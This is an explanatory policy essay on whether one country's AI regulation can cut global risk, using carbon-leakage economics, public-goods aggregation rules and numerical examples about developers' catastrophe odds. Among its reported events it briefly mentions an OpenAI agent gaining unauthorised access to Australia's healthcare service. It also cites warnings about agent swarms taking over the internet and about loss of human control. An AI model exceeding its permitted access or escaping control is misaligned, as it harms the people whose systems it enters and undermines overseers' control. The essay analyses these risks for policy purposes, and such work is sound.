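# Does regulating a global technology work when only a few jurisdictions act? Lessons from climate policy, software and hardware

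## The question, the basic terms and who regulates AI today

Unilateral regulation means rules that one jurisdiction adopts without matching rules elsewhere. The jurisdiction may be a country, a state within a federation, or a bloc such as the European Union (EU). When people make and use the regulated technology worldwide, such rules can lower the risk for everyone, push the risky activity to places without rules, or lead other governments to follow. Climate policymakers have faced this problem for decades, because a country that taxes its own carbon emissions has to consider what its competitors will do. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises it again, and in the United States it became an election issue in the autumn of 2026.

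The American dispute centred on China. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that asked the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of autonomous agents (programs that act on their own) powerful enough to take over the internet, according to Garekar's (2026) *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Amodei wanted democratic governments to coordinate safety standards and negotiate with China. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's main rivals, backed the call. President Donald Trump did not back it, and told reporters the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted the need for some guardrails but said losing the American lead would threaten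 national security, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two weeks later Trump had dinner with Amodei but still argued that strict regulation could let China overtake the United States, according to Kitson's (2026) *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*.

Phillips (2026), in *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*, listed the concern that China would get ahead as the main argument against regulation, above doubts about the competence of Congress and the view that doomsday fears are overblown. *Regulate or Compete?* traces this old argument in American technology policy through earlier fights over privacy rules and breaking up the largest technology companies. The belief that the US lead is short makes the argument urgent for AI. In Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026), David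 Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months.

### Sunstein's reply

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, addresses the bluntest form of the argument, that domestic rules make no sense without an agreement with China. In *AI Regulation and the China Question*, Sunstein (2026) first asks what kind of regulation the objector has in mind.

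In the United States, neighbours can sue a polluting power plant for nuisance, and the Clean Air Act limits what the plant may emit. The smoke harms people nearby, and these laws reduce that harm whatever other countries do, so nobody argues that they should wait for China to adopt similar ones. The laws may still be bad if they cost more than they are worth, but that depends on domestic costs and benefits.

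Sunstein thinks the objection is probably also wrong for climate change, which looks like a harder case because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from. A plant that burns less coal also emits less of the other pollutants that make people ill and shorten their lives, and the country that acts gets those health benefits. Each tonne avoided also slightly reduces warming, which benefits Americans a little even if no other country cuts its emissions. Economists try to judge whether the benefits exceed the costs by using the social cost of carbon, an estimate in money of the damage that one more tonne does. Sunstein also considers the idea that a country should hold back its own rules as a bargaining chip, but thinks domestic action is more likely to spur other countries to act. Sunstein offers no evidence for this and concedes that the claim would need a lot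 of support.

American companies that build AI are already subject to criminal law and to the laws on libel, trespass and fraud, and few people would suspend those laws until China had equivalents. Sunstein imagines an AI Regulatory Commission that would build on them, much as the Federal Trade Commission built on older law, and go somewhat further, for instance to protect property and cybersecurity. If the commission's purpose is to prevent harm inside the United States, the case for it mostly doesn't depend on what China does.

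The objection still has some force against particular rules. Sunstein breaks it into two intuitions: a country that stifles its own AI industry will fall behind, and it will gain nothing in return because the same harms will arise anyway. A badly designed rule could fit that description. For example, a rule meant to prevent AI-launched cyberattacks might make the country less safe if it also delayed the AI tools that defend against them. Sunstein therefore supports a commission only if it addresses serious domestic risks, leaves desirable innovation alone and does not endanger American interests.

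This reply succeeds against the blanket claim, and fraud is a good example of what it covers. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at New York University whom Phillips quotes, points out that criminals use AI for fraud every day and wants the makers of the technology to bear some responsibility for it. A rule that gave them some responsibility would have value even if China had no equivalent.

Its value would be limited, though, because harms from AI can cross borders, whereas a power plant and its neighbours are under the same courts. An American fraud victim may have lost money to a caller in another country who uses a model from a third, and a duty on American developers does nothing about that caller. Breaches of cybersecurity, which Sunstein places among the domestic concerns, cross borders even more easily. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) mentions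 an agent from OpenAI, an American developer, that gained unauthorised access to Australia's state healthcare service. For Sunstein's argument, a harm therefore counts as domestic only when the same law reaches both the damage and a person or organisation that could have prevented it. This need not be the developer, since a domestic bank or hospital that uses a foreign model carelessly is easy enough to sue.

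A reader named Matt Reardon raised a different difficulty in a comment under Sunstein's essay. Reardon agreed that some regulations are worthwhile regardless of competition, but said the current debate is about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Such rules would restrict the development of the most capable systems, and developing those systems might let one country win everything. Reardon stressed that this is very uncertain and bears little resemblance to the small, well-understood trade-offs of emissions policy.

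This is only a blog comment, but it describes the actual proposals better than the analogy with nuisance suits does. In June 2026 Amodei asked for mandatory tests of AI models for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of human control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). An epidemic that begins with a model in one country will spread to others. A rule that binds only American developers reduces only the danger they create, and Americans remain exposed to the rest.

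Sunstein's point about climate, that partly reducing a shared danger still helps, is a partial answer. It is true of carbon, because each tonne does a small share of the damage, but it may be much less true of a danger that one developer could cause alone.

### Models, weights and compute

The most contested rules concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time, so a model that was at the frontier in 2024 is ordinary in 2026. Such a model is a very large mathematical function. Its developer chooses the structure, then trains the model on huge quantities of text, images and computer code to set the values of many billions of numbers, called weights. The weights fit in a file, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model, copy it or train it further.

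A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. Customers send requests over the internet and receive answers but never hold the weights, so the provider can monitor use, refuse some requests and shut the model off. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download and run. Once someone downloads them, the developer has no practical way to recall the copies or see what people do with them.

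A government can order a provider to switch off a hosted model, but no comparable order would remove an open-weight model from the computers of those who already have it. Events in June 2026 showed this difference. On 12 June the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of concern that users could get round their safeguards against cyberattacks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, report that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that any business could download and run on its own hardware.

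Compute is the processing power used to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, usually thousands of them together in a data centre. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of compute, and so does serving it to millions of users. Chips are physical goods that must be manufactured and shipped, which gives governments a point of control that a file of weights does not offer.

### Leakage as arithmetic

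Economists who study climate policy have a simple way to keep account of what a unilateral rule achieves. The leakage rate is the increase in harm or activity outside the regulating area, divided by the reduction inside it. Only changes that the rule causes count. Multiplying the domestic reduction by the leakage rate gives the increase abroad, and subtracting this from the domestic reduction leaves the change for the world as a whole:

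global reduction = domestic reduction × (1 − leakage rate)

Suppose a rule cuts a country's emissions by 100 units. If the leakage rate is 27%, emissions abroad rise by 27 units, perhaps because foreign factories take over some of the country's sales. Global emissions then fall by 100 × (1 − 0.27) = 73 units.

The rate can also be negative. At −10%, foreign emissions also fall by 10 units, which might happen if the rule led someone to invent cleaner machinery that foreign firms then adopted. The world's emissions then fall by 100 × (1 + 0.10) = 110 units, more than the 100 units the country cut at home.

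At 100% leakage, the rule only moves emissions from one place to another. Above 100%, it increases them. At 120%, for example, the net reduction is 100 × (1 − 1.20) = −20, so the world emits 20 units more than it would have without the rule. This can happen if a factory closes in a country with clean electricity and reopens where the power comes from coal.

These three rates are chosen for illustration. For carbon, economists have modelled and measured the real ones for decades.

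The formula helps separate claims that people often confuse when debating China. "The same harms will arise anyway" can mean that American rules would drive developers, customers or money to China, so that activity there grows. This is a claim that leakage is about 100%. Some people even expect the work to move to less careful developers, which would put the rate above 100%. But the phrase can also mean that China will build dangerous systems whatever the United States does, which is not leakage. Suppose American developers account for 100 units of some risk and developers elsewhere for 150. If an American rule removes the 100 and the others carry on as before, leakage is zero and global risk falls by the full 100 units, to 150. Whether this counts as a success depends on how the units combine into actual damage, which the formula doesn't measure.

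The leakage rate also leaves out the other half of the objection, the fear of falling behind. Any income or military advantage the regulating country loses should be weighed against the global reduction. That loss affects the leakage rate only if a change in which country leads makes the technology itself more dangerous.

The arithmetic works for carbon because everyone accepts the unit. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whether it comes from Texas or Guangdong, and governments keep inventories of emissions. AI risk has no agreed unit. One could measure the number of frontier models, the compute that developers use, the reported incidents or the estimated probability of a catastrophe, and these can move in different directions. For example, a rule might reduce the number of frontier models while the remaining ones become more dangerous. Anyone who states a leakage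 rate for AI risk as a percentage must therefore invent a unit first. For AI, the formula is useful only as a guide to reasoning. It shows which quantities an argument depends on and what someone would have to believe about them.

### Binding rules in December 2026

How much AI regulation is unilateral depends on who else has rules. The European, Chinese and state entries are based on Graylin and Rosenwasser's 1 July 2026 comparison of the three main regions. The federal entry covers events up to early December.

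| Jurisdiction | Rules for advanced models | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act: risk assessment, adversarial testing and incident reporting for general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk | Binding; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| China | Security assessment and filing before a service opens to the public | Binding; over 700 models on file by the end of 2025 |
| California | SB 53, a frontier-safety law that includes incident reporting | Binding since January 2026 |
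| New York | RAISE Act | Takes effect in 2027 |
| United States, federal | Pre-release review and a safety accord | Voluntary |

Adversarial testing means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The EU requires it only for models it considers capable of large-scale harm. The EU and California rules also apply to foreign companies that offer their models there. Illinois passed SB 315, a bill that requires incident reporting, in May 2026.

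At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary promises from AI companies. An executive order of June 2026 let companies decide whether the government should review their new models before release. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and independent audits. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House had announced no means of enforcing it and Congress remained at an impasse (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Deadlines followed on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets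 deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

Washington can still act on AI under older laws. The June order against Anthropic's models was based on export controls, which require a licence to supply listed goods, software or technology to foreigners. Garekar explains that the government used them because it had no safety law specific to AI.

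The table shows that China regulates its AI industry, contrary to the premise that Beijing leaves it alone. Rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see online, date from 2021 and 2022. Rules for synthetic text, images, audio and video took effect in January 2023, and measures for generative AI, which produces such material on request, followed in August. A company that offers a generative service to the public must put it through a security assessment and file information with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which can fine or suspend providers. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that American developers already had the reciprocity they said they were waiting for.

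China's AI rules aim mainly to control information and limit harms inside the country. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), an American think tank, examined the first three sets of rules, the last still in draft, and found that information control was a central goal of all three. The draft rules for generative AI required training data and outputs to be "true and accurate", which chatbots may be unable to guarantee. The rules also protect workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, limit price discrimination and require labels on synthetic content. Sunstein says a country need not wait for others before addressing such largely domestic harms. The filing duty applies to services for the public, so a developer can train a powerful model and use it internally without having to file.

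China's newer AI safety governance framework 3.0, of September 2026, does address catastrophic risks. According to Carr, it covers chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, highly autonomous systems and the loss of human control, and it proposes continual safety evaluations and ways to intervene in an emergency. Carr mentions no penalty for companies that ignore it. Carr also quotes a Carnegie analysis that described the framework as a way to advance frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation, but that analysis dates from October 2025 and must concern an earlier version. For the risks Reardon had in mind, Beijing seems to rely on guidance, as Washington relies on pledges, while the EU and California have binding law.

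Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China reviews AI services before release and still has a fast-moving industry, with several developers at or near the frontier. This is good evidence against the idea that any pre-release review cripples a national industry. It is weaker evidence about the effects of the tests Amodei proposed, because a company can often fix a forbidden answer with a filter or some further training, while a model found to help with biological weapons may need months of work or may never be fit for release.

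## How the risks from separate countries add up

In the earlier example, an American rule removed 100 of the world's 250 units of risk. That might cut the chance of a disaster by 40% or hardly change it, depending on how individual contributions combine into a global outcome (the aggregation rule).

The idea comes from the economics of public goods. A public good, such as clean air, is something everyone can enjoy once it exists, without leaving less for anyone else. Protection against a global danger fits this definition.

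### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists used to treat the supply of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes two alternatives. Everyone gets the smallest individual contribution under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (Varian) illustrates the rules with walls that defend a city, and *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007) uses similar categories for international problems. In the table, x₁ to xₙ are the contributions and X is what everyone gets.

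| Rule | Formula | Defending a city | Among countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | One wall, whose strength depends on all the builders' work together | Limiting climate change |
| Weakest link | X = min(x₁, …, xₙ) | One wall of uneven height, which is only as good as its lowest point | Eradicating a disease |
| Best shot | X = max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Several walls, of which only the highest matters | Deflecting an asteroid |

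What a country achieves by acting alone depends on which rule applies. If contributions add up, its effort counts in full whatever the others do. If the weakest link decides, effort above the lowest country's level achieves nothing. Under the best-shot rule, one capable country can protect everyone. The rules also affect how willing people are to contribute. Hirshleifer expected voluntary contributions to fall short least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer confirmed this in experiments, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989).

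Varian also shows that when people differ in how easily they can take precautions, a larger group makes a system more reliable under the sum rule and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. This is because a larger group is more likely to include both someone who finds precautions easy and someone who finds them hard. The best legal remedy under the sum rule is to penalise whoever could have reduced the danger most easily. The weakest-link rule instead requires a standard of care that binds everyone, which a single country cannot impose on the world.

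The weakest-link rule is often less strict in practice than in theory, though. In Hirshleifer's own example, each resident of a low-lying island builds a dyke along part of the shore, and the sea floods everyone over the lowest stretch. Brooks, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, objects that a nervous resident could build a dyke all the way round their own land. On a square island split between two people, each has a shoreline two sides long, and a full ring takes three. The ring therefore costs half as much again for the same height, but it works even if the neighbour builds nothing. If both want protection, it is still wasteful, because they pay for five lengths of dyke when four would have enclosed the whole island. An assessment of any supposed weakest-link danger should therefore consider whether a country could protect itself separately, and at what price.

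### Why every tonne of carbon counts

Warming follows the sum rule closely. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, and much of it stays there for centuries, so the temperature depends on the total that humanity has emitted. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, finds that this relationship is nearly linear, with each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide adding about 0.45 °C (likely range 0.27 to 0.63 °C). A country that avoids emitting a billion tonnes therefore prevents only about 0.00045 °C of warming, but it does so even if no other country cuts its emissions.

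Damage from warming may not rise in proportion to temperature. The IPCC cannot rule out abrupt changes, such as a strong increase in the melting of Antarctic ice, and these become more likely as the planet warms. A tonne of emissions may therefore do more harm in a hotter world, but the harm does not depend on which country emitted it. The physics supports Sunstein's argument for a country cutting its emissions even if others do not.

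### Which rule fits which AI risk

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies all three rules to AI. It places shared standards for safety assessment under the sum rule, and calls for broad participation so that developers don't move to places with lighter regulation. It applies the weakest-link rule to unsafe development, which could endanger everyone wherever it happens, much as a disease can start in one country and cross borders. Its best-shot examples are breakthroughs in robustness or in formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification), which others could adopt once one group had made them.

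This classification is mainly about remedies. A government considering acting alone also needs to know how the risks from separate countries combine, which varies by type of risk. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and on people's autonomy.

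Malicious use of an open-weight model comes closest to the weakest-link rule. An attacker needs only one suitable model, and one release can supply everyone, so restraint by other developers helps little. Suppose three models are free to download and score 70, 60 and 50 on a test of how much they help with cyberattacks. If a government had blocked the release of the model scoring 50, attackers would be no worse off, but blocking the one scoring 70 would have left them unable to carry out an attack that requires 65. A country can therefore reduce this danger on its own only if its developers made the most dangerous open model, and only down to the level of the next best one. An American law on releases, for example, would not have stopped the Chinese company Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.2.

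Brooks's objection applies here, because a hospital or bank can secure its own network against attackers who use such models. This costs more than preventing the release would have, but it doesn't require foreign cooperation. A country would find it much harder to isolate itself from an epidemic that someone started with a model's help.

Gradual social harm is the easiest risk for a country to reduce alone. If employers in a country use AI to replace staff, or people there leave more and more of their decisions to it, most of the effects stay in that country, and its labour and consumer laws can reach the people involved. The worldwide harm is the sum of the national totals, and each country can lower its own. Trade links these totals to some extent, because a company barred from automating a task can lose orders to a foreign competitor that automates it.

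Defences look like best-shot goods. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, used Barrett's categories to analyse the development of AI far more capable than humans. It classed the technical problem of keeping such AI safe as a "single best effort", like asteroid defence, which at least one country may find worth supplying alone. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international Safety Project with exceptional computing power and access to models. The project would publish its safety findings for all countries. The American and British governments, among others, would probably have to lead it, because perceptions of the risk differ around the world.

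Deflecting an asteroid protects every country, including those that did nothing, whereas a method for controlling AI protects the world only from the developers who use it. One country can discover a method that everyone could use, but it cannot make them adopt it. It might not even want to share the method, because safety research overlaps with research on capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues give the example of better tools for understanding what happens inside a model, which might improve oversight but also help people build more powerful and riskier applications.

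A different problem is that governments might race to build a superhuman system or keep its benefits for themselves. AI Impacts put this under "mutual restraint", Barrett's category for goods that depend on countries not doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. One country can't supply that restraint on behalf of the others. The analysis assumed that governments would lead AI development, but so far companies have.

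Many people treat loss of control of a frontier system as a weakest-link danger. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, wrote that reckless development at any AI organisation threatens the employees of all the others. This is true in the sense that, if one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, no one else's caution can make up for it afterwards. But before then, each developer adds its own chance of failure, and a government can lower that chance for some developers even if it cannot affect the others.

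### Ten developers

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and one catastrophe is enough. Suppose also that the chances are independent, so that a failure at one developer makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The world gets through the year only if all ten do, and each does so with probability 0.99. The total chance of catastrophe is

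1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

Now the country where three of them work introduces rules that halve their chance to 0.5% each:

1 − (0.99⁷ × 0.995³) ≈ 8.2%

The rules removed half the danger from three developers out of ten, and the world's risk fell by about a seventh.

But developers probably aren't equally dangerous. Suppose three leaders with the most powerful systems have a 3% chance each, and seven followers have a 0.2% chance each. The total is 1 − (0.97³ × 0.998⁷), or about 10.0%, almost the same as before. If the rules halve each leader's chance to 1.5%, the total falls to about 5.8%. Halving each follower's chance instead would reduce the total only to about 9.4%.

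*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that coalitions are often better placed to deal with AI risks than individual companies or countries, because those risks are global. In this example, a coalition's share of the danger matters much more than its number of members. One country with the three leaders achieves about seven times as much as a coalition of all the others.

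Nobody knows which set of numbers is more accurate. Leaders have more capable systems, which could do more damage, but they may also have larger safety teams. A follower desperate to catch up might take risks that a leader would not.

The example also shows how much leakage would cancel the benefit. With equal developers, the seven unregulated ones would only have to become slightly more reckless, with each one's chance rising from 1% to about 1.2%. In the version with leaders and followers, each follower's chance would have to more than quadruple, from 0.2% to about 0.85%.

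Under a strict weakest-link rule, the world's risk would equal that of the least careful developer, so regulation that did not reach that developer would not change the total. If nine developers each posed a 1% risk and the tenth posed a 5% risk, the total would be 5% however careful the nine became.

How well that rule fits the real world depends largely on whether developers' failures are independent. Developers use similar training methods, and one hidden flaw in a common method could make all of them fail in the same year. In the extreme case, where ten equal developers always fail together or not at all, the total chance is 1%, compared with 9.6% if their failures are independent. Halving the chance of failure at three of them then does nothing, because the other seven still fail whenever the flaw causes a failure. At the opposite extreme, no two developers fail in the same year, and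 the chances add up to 10%. The independent case is close to this because each developer's chance is small.

| | Ten equal developers | Three leaders, seven followers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance at each developer | 1% | 3% for leaders, 0.2% for followers |
| Total if failures are independent | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| The same, after halving the chance at three developers (the leaders in the second case) | 8.2% | 5.8% |
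| Total if failures share one cause | 1% | 3% |
| The same, after halving the chance at three developers (the leaders in the second case) | 1% | 1.5% |

In practice, failures at different developers are probably partly linked. These links weaken the case for acting alone if the danger is spread evenly across developers, but if a few leaders account for most of it, regulating them works well whether or not their failures are linked.

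Matt Reardon objects that AI is unlike emissions. Part of the answer is that the probability of a catastrophe can rise or fall by small steps, even though the catastrophe itself would be a large harm. A country that lowers that probability by a few percentage points has done something valuable, even if it cannot lower it to zero.

### When it helps to postpone a danger

The example covers a single year, but the risk accumulates over time. Lowering the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 10.0% to 5.8% reduces the chance of at least one within a decade from about 65% to about 45%, and lengthens the average wait for the first from ten years to about 17. If the yearly chance never falls any further, even a successful rule mostly delays a catastrophe, and its value depends a good deal on what people do with the extra time.

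Delaying carbon emissions achieves little by itself. Because warming depends on cumulative emissions, a tonne that a factory emits in 2036 adds about as much to the eventual temperature as one it emits in 2031. Forster (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimated that human-caused warming had reached 1.37 °C in 2025. The IGCC summary of these indicators puts the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, or around three years of current emissions. If the world halved its emissions and cut them no further, the budget would still run out in about six years. The extra three years would be useful mainly for building power stations and factories that don't emit carbon.

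The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a new kind of system carries a one-time 10% chance of catastrophe when it arrives, and each year of preparation cuts that chance by a tenth. A two-year delay spent preparing reduces it to 8.1%. If nobody prepares during the delay, the chance is still 10%. People get two more safe years, which is worth something, but they also go without any good the system would have done in that time.

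Preparation can mean better defences. Varian analyses a contest in which the outcome depends on the difference between a defender's effort and an attacker's. If defence is cheaper than attack, relative to what each side has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender needs only enough effort to deter further attacks. If attack is cheaper, the defender has to make the maximum effort and the attacker keeps trying. Delay is especially valuable if it lasts until defence becomes cheaper, for instance because engineers have fixed the flaws that a new model could exploit.

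Researchers and institutions also need time. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may expose society to serious harm. A slower arrival eases the dilemma by letting researchers gather more evidence before governments have to decide. Blomquist and colleagues add that adding safety measures once a system is in use will probably be far harder than building them in beforehand. In a statement quoted in Revaluing Care's *AI for the Common Good?*, Anthropic makes a similar case for having the option to slow or pause frontier development, so that alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) and society's institutions can keep up.

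Delay can fail to help even when people intend to use the time well. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety research requires the systems that a rule holds back. A ban on training those systems would therefore stop that research too. A rule that delays only the release lets developers keep studying the system. This helps with dangers that come from customers, but much less with loss of control, which could happen inside the developer's own data centre.

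Also, a country can only delay releases that its laws cover. If it holds back a dangerous open-weight model for two years but a foreign company releases an equivalent after six months, attackers wait only six months. If the foreign model is already available, they don't have to wait at all.

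## Carbon leakage: what climate policy loses and gains abroad

In the example of ten equal developers, the benefit of regulating three of them disappeared if the seven outside the regulating country became just slightly more reckless. Climate economists have spent decades studying whether emissions similarly rise abroad when a country cuts its own.

Much of their evidence comes from emissions trading systems. A government limits total emissions from certain industries and issues allowances up to that limit. Companies need one allowance for each tonne they emit and can trade allowances with each other, which puts a price on emissions. The EU started its system in 2005. By 2025, 38 systems covered about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*).

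A carbon price can affect emissions in other countries by moving production, lowering fuel prices, changing incomes and spreading cleaner technology. Only the last of these clearly lowers emissions abroad.

### Lost sales and relocated factories

Suppose European steelmakers have to buy allowances and their foreign competitors do not. The European companies either raise their prices and lose customers, or keep prices down and earn less. Mills abroad then make some of the steel that European mills would have made, and emissions there rise. Over time, European companies may also build their next plant abroad or move an existing one. Cameron and Baudry (2022), in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, call this longer-term effect investment leakage and group it with lost sales as the competition channel.

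The cost of moving limits this channel of leakage, because a company gains from relocating only if it saves more than it spends on the move. Cameron and Baudry describe a 1993 model in which many companies may leave at once when a new rule pushes the burden past that point. Transport costs also protect domestic producers, especially those that make heavy, cheap goods.

Customers don't treat foreign and domestic goods as identical. The Armington elasticity measures how readily they switch between the two. Estimates vary a good deal, and modellers who choose a higher value get more leakage. Babiker (2005) assumed that energy-intensive goods from different countries were perfect substitutes and that factories in developing countries would become more efficient as they grew, and found a leakage rate above 100%. Mathiesen and Mæstad (2004) studied only steel and let steelmakers change their production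 methods and inputs, and so found roughly half the leakage that broader models usually find.

### Cheaper fuel for everyone else

When a country burns less coal, oil and gas, world demand for them falls. Their prices then drop, so people in other countries use more. This can happen even if no factory moves and no company loses a sale to a foreign competitor.

How much leakage results depends mainly on what fuel producers do when the price falls. A simple version of the calculation has one fuel and one world price. Let S be the world's supply of the fuel and F the amount used outside the regulating country. When the price falls by 1%, producers cut their output by s per cent and foreign users increase their consumption by d per cent. The price has to fall until the lower output and the extra foreign use together match the amount that the country no longer burns. Foreign users' share of that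 amount is the leakage rate:

leakage rate = dF / (sS + dF)

If foreigners use 90% of the world's fuel, d is 0.5 and s is 1, the leakage rate is 0.45 / 1.45, or about 31%. If producers respond twice as strongly, so that s is 2, the rate falls to about 18%. If they pump the same amount whatever the price, s is 0 and the rate is 100%, because foreigners burn every barrel the country gives up.

Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026) use a fuller theory in *Understanding Carbon Leakage* and reach the same conclusion about the direction of these effects. They also show that the fuel and competition channels reinforce each other. In their simulations of EU policy, the fuel channel causes more leakage than the competition channel unless producers respond quite strongly to prices and users quite weakly.

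Other models give conflicting estimates of the size of the effect. Cameron and Baudry cite one in which tightening the EU trading system causes leakage of 60 to 70% through the fuel channel alone. In another, total leakage never exceeds 15%, because the modellers assumed that foreign demand for fuel eventually reaches a limit, that transporting fuel is costly and that even the less strict countries put a small price on carbon.

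Cameron and Baudry found no study that measured this channel after a climate policy, partly because Europe's demand for fossil fuels had not yet fallen much. The closest evidence comes from the American shale boom, which made gas cheaper than coal and sharply reduced domestic demand for coal. American mines replaced the lost sales with exports, but the total amount of coal traded internationally stayed about the same because these exports displaced coal from other suppliers. Cameron and Baudry read this as a sign that leakage for coal could be 100%. The unchanged total makes that doubtful, since it may mean that foreign buyers burned about as much coal as before but bought it from different mines.

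A border carbon adjustment, which charges importers the domestic carbon price, does not stop fuel from getting cheaper abroad. Weisbach and Kortum (2023) point out that a tax on extracting fuel instead raises the world price. This gives foreign users a reason to burn less, but it also gives foreign producers a reason to extract more.

AI regulation could have a similar side effect. If a rule led American developers to buy fewer chips, developers elsewhere might get chips sooner or at a lower price. Chip supply would probably change little at first, because factories take years to build and are expensive to leave idle. In the formula, s would then be close to 0, and foreign buyers would take most of the chips that Americans gave up unless another law stopped them.

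### Changes in income

Carbon pricing also changes what people earn, and therefore what they buy. If an industry loses sales, its employees and owners have less to spend on imports, so foreign factories emit less. But the foreign companies that win those sales have more to spend, which can raise emissions. It is uncertain whether this income channel increases or reduces leakage overall. Chen and colleagues cite two studies that argue it could produce negative leakage and one that found it adds to positive leakage. Economists find this channel hard to isolate because it is a consequence of the others.

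### Cleaner technology

Cameron and Baudry divide the spread of technology into three steps. Companies that face a carbon price develop or adopt cleaner methods, those methods reach countries without a carbon price, and companies there use them to emit less.

There is good evidence that climate policy increases low-carbon innovation at home, but less evidence about its effects abroad. Calel (2020) found that the EU's emissions trading system raised low-carbon patenting and research at the British companies it covered by 20 to 30% compared with other British companies. The spread of green inventions to poorer countries is limited. Of the green inventions that companies patented in one member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and then also patented abroad, only 22% were patented outside the group, three-quarters of them in China. Cameron and Baudry found no studies on whether such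 transfers lowered emissions in the receiving countries.

Most modellers leave this channel out by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the policy, which probably makes their leakage estimates too high. When Gerlagh and Kuik (2014) let inventors respond to prices in their model, the total leakage rate could become negative even if technology spread only moderately well between countries. Mehling (2023), in *Supply-Side Crediting to Manage Climate Policy Spillover Effects*, also expects the spread of low-carbon technology to prevent leakage, but only with much more investment.

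### What the models predict

Chen and colleagues reviewed research on leakage from emissions trading. They searched two databases in May 2024 for articles in English, screened more than a thousand and kept 79. They then dropped studies that had measured the effects of existing systems but had a medium or high risk of bias, which left 64. Of these, 41 were modelling studies, in which economists simulate a policy in advance, and the other 23 measured what happened after a system began.

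Twenty-five of the modelling studies gave leakage rates that could be compared, ranging from −8.25% to 90% with a mean of 27.27%. Chen and colleagues call the mean illustrative, and it should not be used as a forecast for any particular country.

To find out why the estimates differ so much, they ran a regression on 217 estimates from these studies. The regression relates each leakage rate to the assumptions behind it:

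| Difference between modelling scenarios | Change in the estimated leakage rate |
|---|---|
| The policy covers 10 more percentage points of world emissions | About 4.7 points lower |
| The policy includes a measure against leakage | About 9 points lower |
| The model covers the whole economy and lets all prices adjust | About 17 points lower |
| The carbon price is higher | Slightly lower |

Taken separately, border carbon adjustments reduced leakage by about 8 percentage points, and subsidies paid to companies in proportion to their output reduced it by about 6.5, though the figure for subsidies was not statistically significant. Neither measure would eliminate the average leakage of 27%, as one would expect if much of it comes through fuel prices, which these measures do not address.

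Adding countries to the regulating group reduces leakage because fewer competitors are free of the carbon price and fewer users can take advantage of cheaper fuel. In the fuel example above, if the group grew from 10% of the world's fuel use to 50%, leakage would fall from 31% to 20%, with no change in how producers or users respond to prices.

Leakage also depends heavily on who joins. In a 2015 model by Paroussos and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, leakage through the competition channel is 28% when the EU acts without China. It falls to 3% if China joins, because China is a large market and produces many energy-intensive goods. Adding a fuel exporter helps more with the fuel channel. For AI, this suggests that a coalition should first try to include the countries where regulated developers' customers and investors would otherwise go, even if there are only one or two such countries.

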